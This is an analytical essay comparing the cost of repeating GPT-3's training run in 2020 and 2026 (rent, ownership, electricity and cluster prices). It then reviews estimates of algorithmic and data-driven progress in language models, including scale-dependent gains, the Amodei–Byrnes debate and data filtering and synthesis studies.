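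Electricity use fell much less than chip time. Patterson and colleagues report that OpenAI measured an average of 325 watts per V100, including each chip's share of the server. The run's 3.55 million V100-hours therefore used 1.27 gigawatt-hours, after adding 10% for cooling and power distribution. Patel and Nishball estimate that 8-bit training on H100s uses 2.46 joules per token, or 0.2 gigawatt-hours for the whole run, about as much as 19 American households use in a year. An H100 system does 31 times as much of this work per hour as a V100 system did but draws about five times as much power, so electricity use fell only about sixfold.

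### Comparing rent with rent

Dividing Li's $4.6 million by Patel and Nishball's $162,000 gives a 28-fold fall. But Li's figure is what a customer would have paid in rent, and Patel and Nishball's is what the run costs a company that owns its chips. At the $2.74 an hour that EconoTimes reported for rented H100s in October 2026, the same 114,000 chip-hours cost

114,000 × $2.74 ≈ $310,000

The cost then falls only 15-fold from $4.6 million. The apparent 28-fold drop was nearly twice as large because only one of the two costs included the cloud company's margin. Using OpenAI's measured speed instead of Li's guess raises the 2020 cost to $5.3 million and the drop to 17-fold.

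Even these two rents are not quite comparable, because Li's $1.50 required a three-year commitment. The run would cost about $270,000 at $2.35 an hour, the typical rate for a one-year H100 contract in March 2026, which is a 20-fold fall. It would cost about $400,000 at October's median advertised price of $3.53, a 13-fold fall. H100 rents were still rising in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes, so the run was probably getting slightly more expensive by then.

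A 17-fold fall in cost between May 2020 and October 2026 is equivalent to about 56 percent more training per dollar each year. That is close to Epoch AI's figure of 49 percent a year for chips at peak speed. Renters of H100s also gained from better utilisation, but they were using a four-year-old chip during a shortage.

The drop is somewhat smaller when ownership costs are compared. Electricity, at an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, adds about $90,000 to the 2020 cost, bringing it to $1.9 million, 12 times the $162,000 for H100s. These two figures come from methods that spread the price of hardware over time differently, but the choice of method makes little difference here. Cottier and colleagues' formula, applied to new H100s at about $31,000 each, gives $130,000 before electricity, about a fourteenth of the $1.8 million for V100s.

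The cost gap between owning and renting is wider on newer chips. If GB200s reached the same 39.5 percent of their 8-bit peak, the run would take about 44,000 chip-hours and cost an owner $100,000, at about $2.27 an hour. EconoTimes put the rent of a B200, which has about the same peak speed, at $9.52 an hour on 28 November. At that price the run would cost $420,000, more than on rented H100s in October.

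### A cluster that finishes in 14.8 days

To compare the price of clusters, the training time has to stay the same. At the December 2024 utilisation, the number of H100s that could repeat GPT-3's run in 14.8 days, or 1.28 million seconds, is

8-bit: 3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (1.28 × 10⁶ × 1,979 × 10¹² × 0.395) ≈ 315

16-bit: 3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (1.28 × 10⁶ × 989 × 10¹² × 0.54) ≈ 460

Each copy of the model in Patel and Nishball's test used 32 chips. Rounding up to whole copies gives 320 chips in 40 servers for the 8-bit run, and 480 chips in 60 servers for the 16-bit run. At $250,000 per server, including storage and networking, the clusters cost $10 million and $15 million.

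This assumes that 320 or 480 chips would be used as efficiently as 128. Patel and Nishball's tests of other models suggest they would be. Utilisation on Llama 3 405B, a larger model from Meta, hardly changed between 576 and 2,304 H100s. On the smaller Llama 3 70B, utilisation in 8-bit training fell only from 38.1 to 35.5 percent as the cluster grew from 64 chips to 2,048.

The cluster therefore costs between a sixteenth and a twenty-fourth of the $238 million estimate for 2020. An installed H100 costs about 1.3 times as much as an installed V100 did, but does 22 times as much of GPT-3's training per hour at 16 bits, or 32 times as much at 8 bits. The ratio is the same if OpenAI used 5,000 chips for twice as long instead of 10,000, because a cluster of half the size would then be enough today.

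The 2020 price is the most uncertain figure and could be wrong by a factor of two. The true drop is probably smaller than estimated, because the V100 estimate starts from a retail price, while Patel and Nishball's price for H100 servers is what a very large customer pays. Their price also dates from August 2025, before rising memory prices made servers more expensive.

A developer buying GB200s could do the 8-bit run on about 125 of them at the same utilisation. They come in racks of 72, so the developer would need two racks, which would cost $7.8 million in total.

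### What the MLPerf times cover

In 2023, the industry consortium MLCommons added a test based on GPT-3 to MLPerf, its set of standard speed tests. The test uses a model of GPT-3's full size but only about one billion tokens, according to Zuhair in *NVIDIA Shatters MLPerf Benchmarks With H100 GPUs*, so it covers about one three-hundredth of OpenAI's run. NVIDIA reported a time of 10.9 minutes on 3,584 H100s, in a joint entry with the cloud company CoreWeave. Results on this test led to headlines about training GPT-3 in minutes.

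Multiplying NVIDIA's times by 300 gives a rough idea of how long the whole run would have taken at the same speed:

| H100s | Test time (minutes) | Chip-hours in the test | Time for 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 64.3 | 549 | 13.4 days |
| 768 | 44.8 | 573 | 9.3 days |
| 3,584 | 10.9 | 651 | 2.3 days |

The row for 512 chips agrees well with Patel and Nishball's measurements. It implies about 165,000 chip-hours for the whole run, compared with 154,000 based on their January 2024 cost. At that rate, 463 H100s could have finished the run in 14.8 days with 2023 software. NVIDIA used 8-bit arithmetic for some layers and 16-bit for others.

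Using more chips makes the run faster but more expensive. The test took 19 percent more chip-hours on 3,584 H100s than on 512, because the chips spent more of their time waiting for one another.

Later records came mostly from larger clusters. Zuhair reports that NVIDIA's Eos supercomputer cut the time to 3.9 minutes. Salvator's *Scaling to New Heights* reports that in the next round NVIDIA used 11,616 H100s and more than tripled the performance of the 3,584-chip entry. That took more than three times as many chips, so the cost of the run barely changed. The larger cluster would train on all 300 billion tokens in about 18 hours. At $31,000 per chip, it would cost about $360 million, more than the estimate for OpenAI's cluster in 2020.

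### NVIDIA's $400,000 cluster

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, made the best-known claim about falling cluster costs at a trade fair in Taiwan in 2023. He said that customers could replace $10 million of CPU servers with $400,000 of GPU servers and still train a large language model. AI Business' *Nvidia CEO* lists all four of the cases he presented:

| Servers | Price | Electricity (GWh) | Models trained |
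|---|---|---|---|
| 960 with CPUs | $10 million | 11 | 1 |
| 48 with GPUs | $10 million | 3.2 | 44 |
| 172 with GPUs | $34 million | 11 | 150 |
| 2 with GPUs | $400,000 | 0.13 | 1 |

Saad explains in *NVIDIA* that the 48 servers cost as much as the CPU cluster, and the 172 servers use as much electricity. The two servers train one model, as the cluster does, for 4 percent of the price and with 1.2 percent of the electricity. Neither report names the model or gives a training time.

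Training GPT-3 on two servers, with 16 H100s between them, would take about 290 days at 8-bit precision with the software of December 2024, or about 400 days with that of January 2024. At 16-bit precision it would take between 14 and 22 months. The servers would also have too little GPU memory, since 16 H100s have 1.3 terabytes in total and training GPT-3 commonly takes 2.8. Engineers could keep some of the data in the servers' ordinary memory, but moving it back and forth would slow the training further. NVIDIA used at least 512 H100s in its 2024 MLPerf entries because the GPT-3 test was so demanding.

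Huang's electricity figures roughly indicate the missing training time. Patel and Nishball's measurements imply that an H100 draws about 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the networking, storage and cooling. At that rate, 0.13 gigawatt-hours would run two servers for about six months. If Huang counted only the servers themselves, at around 7.5 kilowatts each, the same electricity would run them for about a year. The 48-server and 172-server cases use almost the same electricity per server, so Huang probably assumed the same period for them.

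Dividing 3.2 gigawatt-hours among 44 models gives 0.07 gigawatt-hours each, about a third of what GPT-3 would need on H100s. Huang's example was therefore probably a model that takes much less computation to train than GPT-3.

Huang's 25-fold saving is the advantage of GPUs over CPUs for a customer willing to wait for months. The comparison also does not measure how costs have changed since 2020, because both of his clusters used hardware available in 2023 and OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 on GPUs.

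A cluster cost means little without a training time, because a developer can always buy fewer chips and wait longer. For GPT-3 on H100s at 8 bits, the relationship is roughly

cluster cost ≈ $145 million ÷ days of training

Ignoring memory limits, a cluster that finishes the run in one day costs about $145 million, and one that takes 290 days costs $500,000. About 20-fold of the 600-fold difference between the 2020 cluster's $238 million and Huang's $400,000 would come from waiting 290 days instead of 14.8. His $10 million GPU cluster is a much better comparison for GPT-3, because its 48 servers could repeat the run in about 12 days with December 2024 software.

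### The cluster figures in Chau's essay

Brian Chau's essay on parallelisation does not give a price for GPT-3's cluster, so it cannot support the claim that the cluster now costs a small fraction of what it did. Its only cluster prices come from a SemiAnalysis passage it quotes about a much larger, one-trillion-parameter model. SemiAnalysis estimated that training that model would cost about $300 million and take 100,000 A100s about three months, and that the hardware would cost "a few billion dollars".

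Those figures are reasonable. Cottier and colleagues' prices for an A100, its server and its network come to about $31,000 per chip, or $3.1 billion for 100,000 chips. Using that many chips for three months takes about 219 million chip-hours, so a $300 million run costs about $1.37 per chip-hour. The cluster costs ten times as much as the run, compared with 45 times for GPT-3 at rental prices, because a three-month run uses up more of the hardware's life than a two-week run.

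### How large the drop is

The cost of repeating GPT-3's training run has fallen 12- to 17-fold, whether we compare rental costs or ownership costs. The cost of a cluster that can complete the run in the original time has fallen 16- to 24-fold. Comparisons that show much larger drops change the kind of cost or the training time as well as the hardware. The H100 figures below are based on December 2024 software, and no amounts are adjusted for inflation.

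| Comparison | Earlier cost | Later cost | What stays the same | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li's rent against H100 ownership cost | $4.6 million | $162,000 | FLOP | 28-fold |
| Rent, 8-bit on H100s | $5.3 million | $310,000 | FLOP, kind of cost | 17-fold |
| Rent, 16-bit on H100s | $5.3 million | $450,000 | FLOP, kind of cost, precision | 12-fold |
| Ownership cost, 8-bit on H100s | $1.9 million | $162,000 | FLOP, kind of cost | 12-fold |
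| Electricity, 8-bit on H100s | 1.27 GWh | 0.2 GWh | FLOP | 6-fold |
| Cluster, 8-bit on H100s | $238 million | $10 million | FLOP, training time | 24-fold |
| Cluster, 16-bit on H100s | $238 million | $15 million | FLOP, training time, precision | 16-fold |
| Cluster that may take 290 days | $238 million | $500,000 | FLOP | 480-fold |
| 2020 cluster against a later run | $238 million | $162,000 | FLOP | 1,500-fold |
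| Huang's CPU and GPU servers, both 2023 | $10 million | $400,000 | One unnamed model | 25-fold |

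## How much algorithms improved, and why the answer depends on scale

Matching GPT-3's loss takes less compute today than it did in 2020, because developers have found better ways to train language models. Estimates of how fast these methods improve range from about 30 percent a year to tenfold a year. The estimates differ partly because people count different things, and partly because the most important improvements save far more compute in a large training run than in a small one.

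### The gain as a shift of a curve

A graph can show performance on the vertical axis and training compute on the horizontal axis, with each step to the right representing a tenfold increase in compute. Training one kind of model at many sizes produces a rising line. A better algorithm reaches the same performance with less compute, so its line is further to the left. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the compute-equivalent gain.

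Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define this gain as a function of compute. For an old and a new algorithm, it is the function f for which

new algorithm trained with C ÷ f(C) FLOP = old algorithm trained with C FLOP

where the equals sign means equal performance. If f(10²⁰) is 4, the new algorithm needs only 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match what the old one does with 10²⁰. When the two lines are parallel, f is the same everywhere, and an experiment at any size will reveal it. When the new line is steeper, f grows with compute and the improvement is scale-dependent. If the old algorithm levels off, no amount of compute lets it match the new one's best results, and the gain at those levels has no finite value.

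Until recently, nearly all estimates assumed parallel lines.

### Image recognition from 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute it took to reach a fixed level of performance. They chose AlexNet's accuracy, which meant the network's five best guesses had to include the right label for 79.1 percent of pictures. They trained a series of later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the FLOP each needed to reach that level.

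EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet. Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, while Moore's law would have made hardware only 11 times better over the same period. The reduction came from making 22 times fewer passes through the training images and doing half as much arithmetic per pass.

The 44-fold figure depends on some fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet had reached 99.6 percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and comparing the later networks with that shorter run would have cut the gain to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also lowered the later networks' learning rate, the size of each update, more smoothly than the public code did, which often made those networks look two to four times as efficient.

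The choice of accuracy target matters even more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated that the compute needed for a network's first guess to be right 60 percent of the time halved every 7.7 months. For 88 percent accuracy, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be a 250,000-fold improvement per year. That rate should not be taken literally, but it shows that an estimate based on a single threshold can be badly misleading.

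Progress was faster in translation than in image recognition. Hernandez and Brown calculated that the original transformer matched a 2014 translation network three years later with 61 times less compute. They thought their 44-fold figure understated progress because it starts with AlexNet and so excludes the gain from AlexNet itself. Scaling up an earlier system until it matched AlexNet might have taken an enormous amount of compute.

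### The estimate of 22,000-fold for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided choosing a threshold by fitting a statistical model to published results. They collected more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, of which about 231 had all the information they needed. Their starting point was a scaling law with separate terms for model size and data:

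L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains no matter how large the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

Ho and colleagues then assumed that better algorithms act like extra parameters and extra data. Each year multiplies N and D by fixed factors, so the formula treats a model published in 2020 as if it were larger, and had trained on more text, than an identical model from 2015. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the two kinds of progress combine as

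1 ÷ T(compute) = 1 ÷ T(parameters) + 1 ÷ T(data)

where each T is a doubling time. To take invented numbers, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8.

The published estimate, which is very uncertain, is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. In the final version of the paper, Ho and colleagues report a halving time of 6.1 months for their preferred formula and 7.5 months across all the formulas they considered, with a 95 percent interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. Compute needs fall by a third each year at the slow end of that interval and more than a hundredfold at the fast end.

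The often quoted 22,000-fold gain comes from extending the central rate over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive. No comparison in their data showed a gain as large as 10,000-fold, and they warn that some improvements might work only at large or only at small scale.

They also estimated that physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, which accounts for 58 percent of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Under a second method, which averages each factor's contribution over every possible order, scaling accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement and algorithms for 5 to 40 percent. Algorithms accounted for only about 7 percent of the improvement between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3.

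### What if some labs have better methods?

The formula assumes that every lab in a given year has equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption is false and can bias the result in either direction.

If the labs with the most data also had the best methods, the formula would attribute their models' whole advantage to data and underestimate algorithmic progress. If labs with better methods used less data because they could stay ahead without more, larger datasets would go with worse methods. Extra data would then look less useful than it is, and the formula would overestimate algorithmic progress.

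Whitfill simulated positive and negative correlations between data and the quality of methods, with a true growth rate of 45 percent a year. A correlation of 0.5 lowered the estimated rate to 16.5 percent, and −0.5 raised it to 93 percent.

There is some evidence that Ho and colleagues overestimated algorithmic progress. The estimated rate of progress from better use of data is the yearly improvement divided by β, the exponent that measures how much extra data helps. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. If the experiments are right and nothing else changes, progress from better use of data was about nine times slower than estimated.

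That correction would lengthen a halving time of eight months to six years and shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first-pass estimate, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. It is probably too large, because experiments on very small models have since found gains well above threefold. Still, Anson Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in an Epoch AI newsletter and gave a revised interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year for his own estimate.

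### Replacing one component at a time

To address this, Whitfill suggested running experiments, in which researchers choose the algorithm and the compute themselves. Gundlach and colleagues did so with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, about a fifty-thousandth of GPT-3's size. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

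| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each step of a layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, functions applied within each layer | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | less than 1.05 |

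Multiplying the individual gains together overstates the total improvement. Their product, which includes the switch from an LSTM to an early transformer, is 21.7, but the modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM when measured.

Nearly all of this shortfall comes from changes made after 2017. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" with four older components. Based on the individual results, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would perform worse than in a Model T because the other parts do not suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

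The size of the shortfall depends on the method of measurement. Those combined gains come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Comparing individual training runs gives a gain of 2.7 over the Retro Transformer, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

Some improvements are hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), up to 3 for better data, and about 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Even with these included, the total improvement was only about 76-fold, smaller than 22,000 by a factor of about 290.

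### The transformer's growing advantage

To find out whether larger models would close the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. All of them learned from the same collection of web text. The researchers subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of the part no model can remove, and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

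LSTM: remaining loss = 39.7 × C^−0.067

modern transformer: remaining loss = 86.2 × C^−0.093

Ten times the compute lowers the transformer's remaining loss by 19 percent but the LSTM's by only 14 percent. For the LSTM to improve by 19 percent too, it needs

10^(0.093 ÷ 0.067) ≈ 24

times the compute. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute.

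The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a total loss of 5.3, and 29 times as efficient at 4.4. Even the 29-fold figure seems to need a short extrapolation, because the largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train by the 6ND rule, and the fitted LSTM curve reaches a loss of 4.4 only at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Extending the curves to compute levels typical of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a 77-fold gain. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, so the later components seem to help by about the same factor at every size. Switching from plain gradient descent to AdamW also barely changed the exponent.

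In sharp contrast, the earlier statistical estimate by Ho and colleagues put the transformer's gain at 8.4-fold for 10²² FLOP and 9.6-fold for 10²⁵. Their formula gives the transformer a fixed percentage reduction in loss and the same scaling exponents as older networks, so the estimated gain can grow only slightly with scale.

### From Kaplan's formula to Chinchilla's

The other scale-dependent improvement came when developers corrected how they divided compute between model size and data. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can double the parameters only by halving the tokens.

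In their 2020 paper on scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using ten times the compute to train a model with about 5.4 times as many parameters on only 1.9 times as many tokens. In 2022, a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann found that developers should instead increase both by a similar factor, about 3.2, and trained a model called Chinchilla this way. Later researchers traced Kaplan and colleagues' error to the small size of their models, to leaving some parameters out of the count, and to the way they raised the learning rate at the start of training.

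Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain by taking Hoffmann's formula for loss as correct:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

They calculated the loss a developer would get by following Kaplan's advice, then the least compute that could achieve the same loss. Kaplan's advice is about as good as the alternative near 10²⁰ FLOP, but above that it makes models too large for their data. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, dividing compute better between model size and data reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

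The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's formula, but OpenAI did not follow it for GPT-3. With GPT-3's compute, the formula gives about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. OpenAI trained a model about a third of that size on three times as much text. According to Hoffmann's formula, a model with about 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens would have matched GPT-3's loss with a third of the compute. If OpenAI had followed Kaplan's formula exactly, switching to Hoffmann's would have reduced the compute by a factor of 11 instead of 3.

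### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer that follows Kaplan's formula | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's division of compute to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Newer components and mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

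The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88 percent of the gains these researchers could reconstruct, not of all progress in language models.

The total gain of 3,360-fold is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisation, many small improvements or errors in their own extrapolation could explain the difference. But the 3,360-fold gain covers 2012 to 2023, at about 2.1-fold a year, while Ho and colleagues' figure starts in 2014. If the compute needed had halved every eight months from 2012, the gain would be about 93,000-fold, so the real gap is closer to 28-fold.

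Mixture-of-experts models may account for some of it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a sevenfold gain from this design at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. In both, the gain grew with compute. Replacing the factor of 2 with 7 would raise the total from 3,360 to about 11,800 and make it even more dependent on scale.

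Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold for small training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. At the pace of Moore's law, hardware would have improved 32-fold in ten years, so a researcher with a small budget may have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

These figures give a rough range for how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues put the growth in compute for notable models at 4.1-fold a year, or about 5.5-million-fold from 2012 to 2023. If the increase in compute comes first, algorithms then add 3,360-fold and account for 34 percent of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. If the algorithms come first, while training runs are still small, they add only about 20-fold and account for 13 percent. Compute accounts for the rest, between 66 and 87 percent. Epoch AI's estimate that scale produced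 two-thirds of the improvement is close to the lower end of that range.

### Fast progress or none, depending on the baseline

Scale-dependent gains also make it hard to say how fast algorithms are improving. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a new mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using the same design but 4.1 times as much compute as the year before.

Each new model needs half the compute of an ordinary transformer trained to the same loss. This gain is always a factor of 2, so by this measure algorithmic progress is zero. Compared with LSTMs, the gain rises by about 63 percent a year, because each new model is larger and LSTMs fall further behind at larger scales. This figure comes from the fitted curves, in which the advantage over an LSTM grows each year by a factor of 4.1^0.39, or 73 percent, with the modern transformer's exponent, and by 4.1^0.33, or 59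 percent, with the Retro Transformer's.

After five years of 63 percent annual growth, the measured gain over LSTMs would be 11 times as large as at the start, even without any new inventions. Both measurements are correct. The comparison with LSTMs shows how much developers today benefit from not using them, while the comparison with ordinary transformers is more useful for judging whether research is still producing better methods.

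Holding compute fixed is another way to separate the effect of new methods from that of larger runs. Forethought did this with figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months if compute grew as it did historically, but about every 13 months if it stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the progress at fixed compute came from the one-time switch to transformers.

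*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme example to show what could happen if compute stopped growing:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect until T rises too. Real algorithms are unlikely to depend on scale this completely. Developers who expect to train ever larger models have good reason to look for methods that work at large scale, and they might find different ones if their compute were fixed.

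### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the 6ND rule. Reaching 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the figure for 2023, means extending their curves by a factor of 65,000. GPT-3 used 24 times as much as that, because the 2023 figure follows the trend for notable models, not the largest ones.

The curves fit the data closely, but over such a distance, small errors in their slopes have large effects. If the difference between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents were 25 percent smaller, the total gain would fall from 3,360-fold to 485-fold; if it were 25 percent larger, the gain would rise to 35,860-fold. These figures assume that the curves are right at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for most of the gain across this range, so their large share is better established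 than the total.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have done little of the same work for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each design and found that one LSTM layer worked better than two at every size they tried. They acknowledge that more extensive tuning could narrow the gap or even change the slopes. Similarly, many researchers thought plain gradient descent was inherently much worse than Adam for transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that made it work nearly as well.

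Every training passage was 128 tokens long, which could bias the comparison either way. LSTMs do worst late in long passages, so a test with passages of 2,048 tokens, as GPT-3 used, might have favoured the transformer more. But the LSTM's updates took account of only 32 tokens at a time, which may have limited what it could learn even from short passages.

The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, so a large company could easily repeat them at a much larger scale. Published results from existing models are unlikely to settle whether gains depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later Epoch AI study that compares models by their benchmark scores, had too few suitable models across different levels of compute to test this.

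The experiments also cover only methods introduced by 2023 and measure only prediction error. They leave out reinforcement learning and methods that let a model reason for longer before it answers.

### Amodei's fourfold and Byrnes's objection

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a faster rate than either study. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from January 2025, he described "compute multipliers", improvements that let a developer reach the same performance for less money. He wrote that leading companies often find multipliers of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and occasionally tenfold. He guessed that the total was about fourfold a year, compared with 1.68-fold in a 2020 paper by his team, which is the rate implied by Hernandez and Brown's doubling time of 16 months.

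Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). A fourfold improvement every year for seven years would compound to about 16,000-fold, which Byrnes finds unbelievable given that developers used transformers throughout that period. He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and the right settings for it, amount to less than tenfold, or about 30 percent a year. That estimate relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models.

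Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice, and gives two examples. Suppose a company buys more chips, and slow communication between them cuts utilisation from 60 to 40 percent. Its engineers then restore it to 60 percent. The company might call that a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but utilisation is no higher than before, and the extra chips already appear in its compute. Or suppose a new chip is faster at low precision, and engineers find a way to train with it that cuts costs 1.3-fold. An outside observer would already count this as better hardware.

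The objection applies to anyone who multiplies Amodei's fourfold figure by the growth in training compute. A total calculated with the 6ND rule counts the useful arithmetic in the run, so it already includes any extra arithmetic that better utilisation allowed. It is less clear that Amodei made this mistake. His examples are in dollars, and he wrote that new hardware has the same effect as better algorithms and that the older 1.68-fold figure left out both hardware and efficiency.

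If his fourfold figure is the total yearly fall in the cost of a given capability, part of it comes from cheaper computation. Dividing four by 1.49, to account for Epoch AI's 49 percent annual improvement in price-performance, leaves about 2.7-fold for everything else. That is close to the 2.8-fold implied by a halving time of eight months.

Some readers replied to Byrnes that Amodei was guessing the rate for 2025, not the average since 2018. Byrnes accepts that this may be true to a small extent, but thinks Amodei's description still implies at least a 3,000-fold improvement over seven years.

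Byrnes also argues that the eight-month estimate counts gains from scaling as gains from new algorithms. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. On Byrnes's account, Ho and colleagues' method would show a tenfold algorithmic gain, or 39 percent a year, even if nobody had improved the transformer.

If newer transformers were no better than older ones trained with the same compute, the method could detect this given enough data on both. But newer models in the data also tended to use more compute, which makes the effects of publication date and compute hard to separate, and the main formula used the same exponents for LSTMs and transformers.

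Ho discusses Gundlach and colleagues' paper in the same Epoch AI newsletter and accepts much of its argument, on which Byrnes also relies. He agrees that earlier estimates, including his own, ignored scale dependence, and that a few scale-dependent changes probably produced much of the measured gain. But he estimates a faster rate, with a best guess of tenfold a year and an 80 percent interval of twofold to 50-fold. His estimate includes better data and the training that follows pretraining, both of which Byrnes puts in separate categories.

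Ho admits that his guess sounds too high for algorithms alone. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, though their designs are not very different. He also doubts that scale dependence explains the rest, because models had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data more likely explains that improvement.

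## The part played by better data

The question of whether scale or algorithms drove progress leaves out a third factor, the text that models learn from. Training compute reflects the amount of text, because the 6ND rule counts every training token, but not its quality. Two models with the same design, size and number of training tokens take the same compute to train, but one trained on textbooks will usually answer science questions better than one trained on advertisements.

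Many estimates of algorithmic progress attribute this difference to better algorithms. If developers used cleaner text in later years, Ho and colleagues' formula counts the resulting improvement as algorithmic progress. Experiments that keep the data fixed, such as those by Gundlach and colleagues, avoid this problem but cannot measure the contribution of better data.

Anson Ho now thinks "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer. In Epoch AI's newsletter, he uses "software progress" instead, which covers both algorithms and data. In the fit from his earlier study, most of the gain came from models needing less data rather than fewer parameters, which could be a sign of better data. But the estimate was very uncertain, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

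### How developers improve training data

Developers filter billions of web pages by training a small classifier to score them, then keeping only the pages that score well. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, describes a filtering method called BETR. The researchers measured how closely each of 10 million pages resembled practice questions from ten standard benchmarks, then trained a classifier to predict that score for the remaining pages. Models trained on the best-scoring tenth of the text matched models trained on all of it with 4.7 times less compute. They needed 1.8 to 2.8 times less compute than models trained on text chosen by the best earlier filters.

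Mixing means choosing how much of each kind of text to use. OpenAI did this by hand for GPT-3. Developers can also find good proportions through small experiments or adjust them during training.

Synthetic data is text that a language model has written. The model may write something new, such as a textbook chapter, or rephrase an existing web page. Rephrasing seems to help models learn facts. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a model often could not answer a question about a fact it had seen 100 times in the same words, but could once it had seen the fact in varied forms.

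Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used small models to rewrite web pages as tables, tutorials, maths problems and lists of questions and answers. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original. The best ordinary web dataset they tested gave an average benchmark score of 13.8, and the mixture with maths problems gave 15.3. Including original text helped, as training on tutorials alone gave 12.3, compared with 14.3 when they were mixed with web pages.

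Rewriting can make even poor pages useful. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality dataset with rewritten low-quality pages, the score rose from 11.8 to 13.0.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* and also found that mixtures work best. With large training sets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text by itself was no faster than web text. The web text was unfiltered, so ordinary filtering might have produced part of the same gain.

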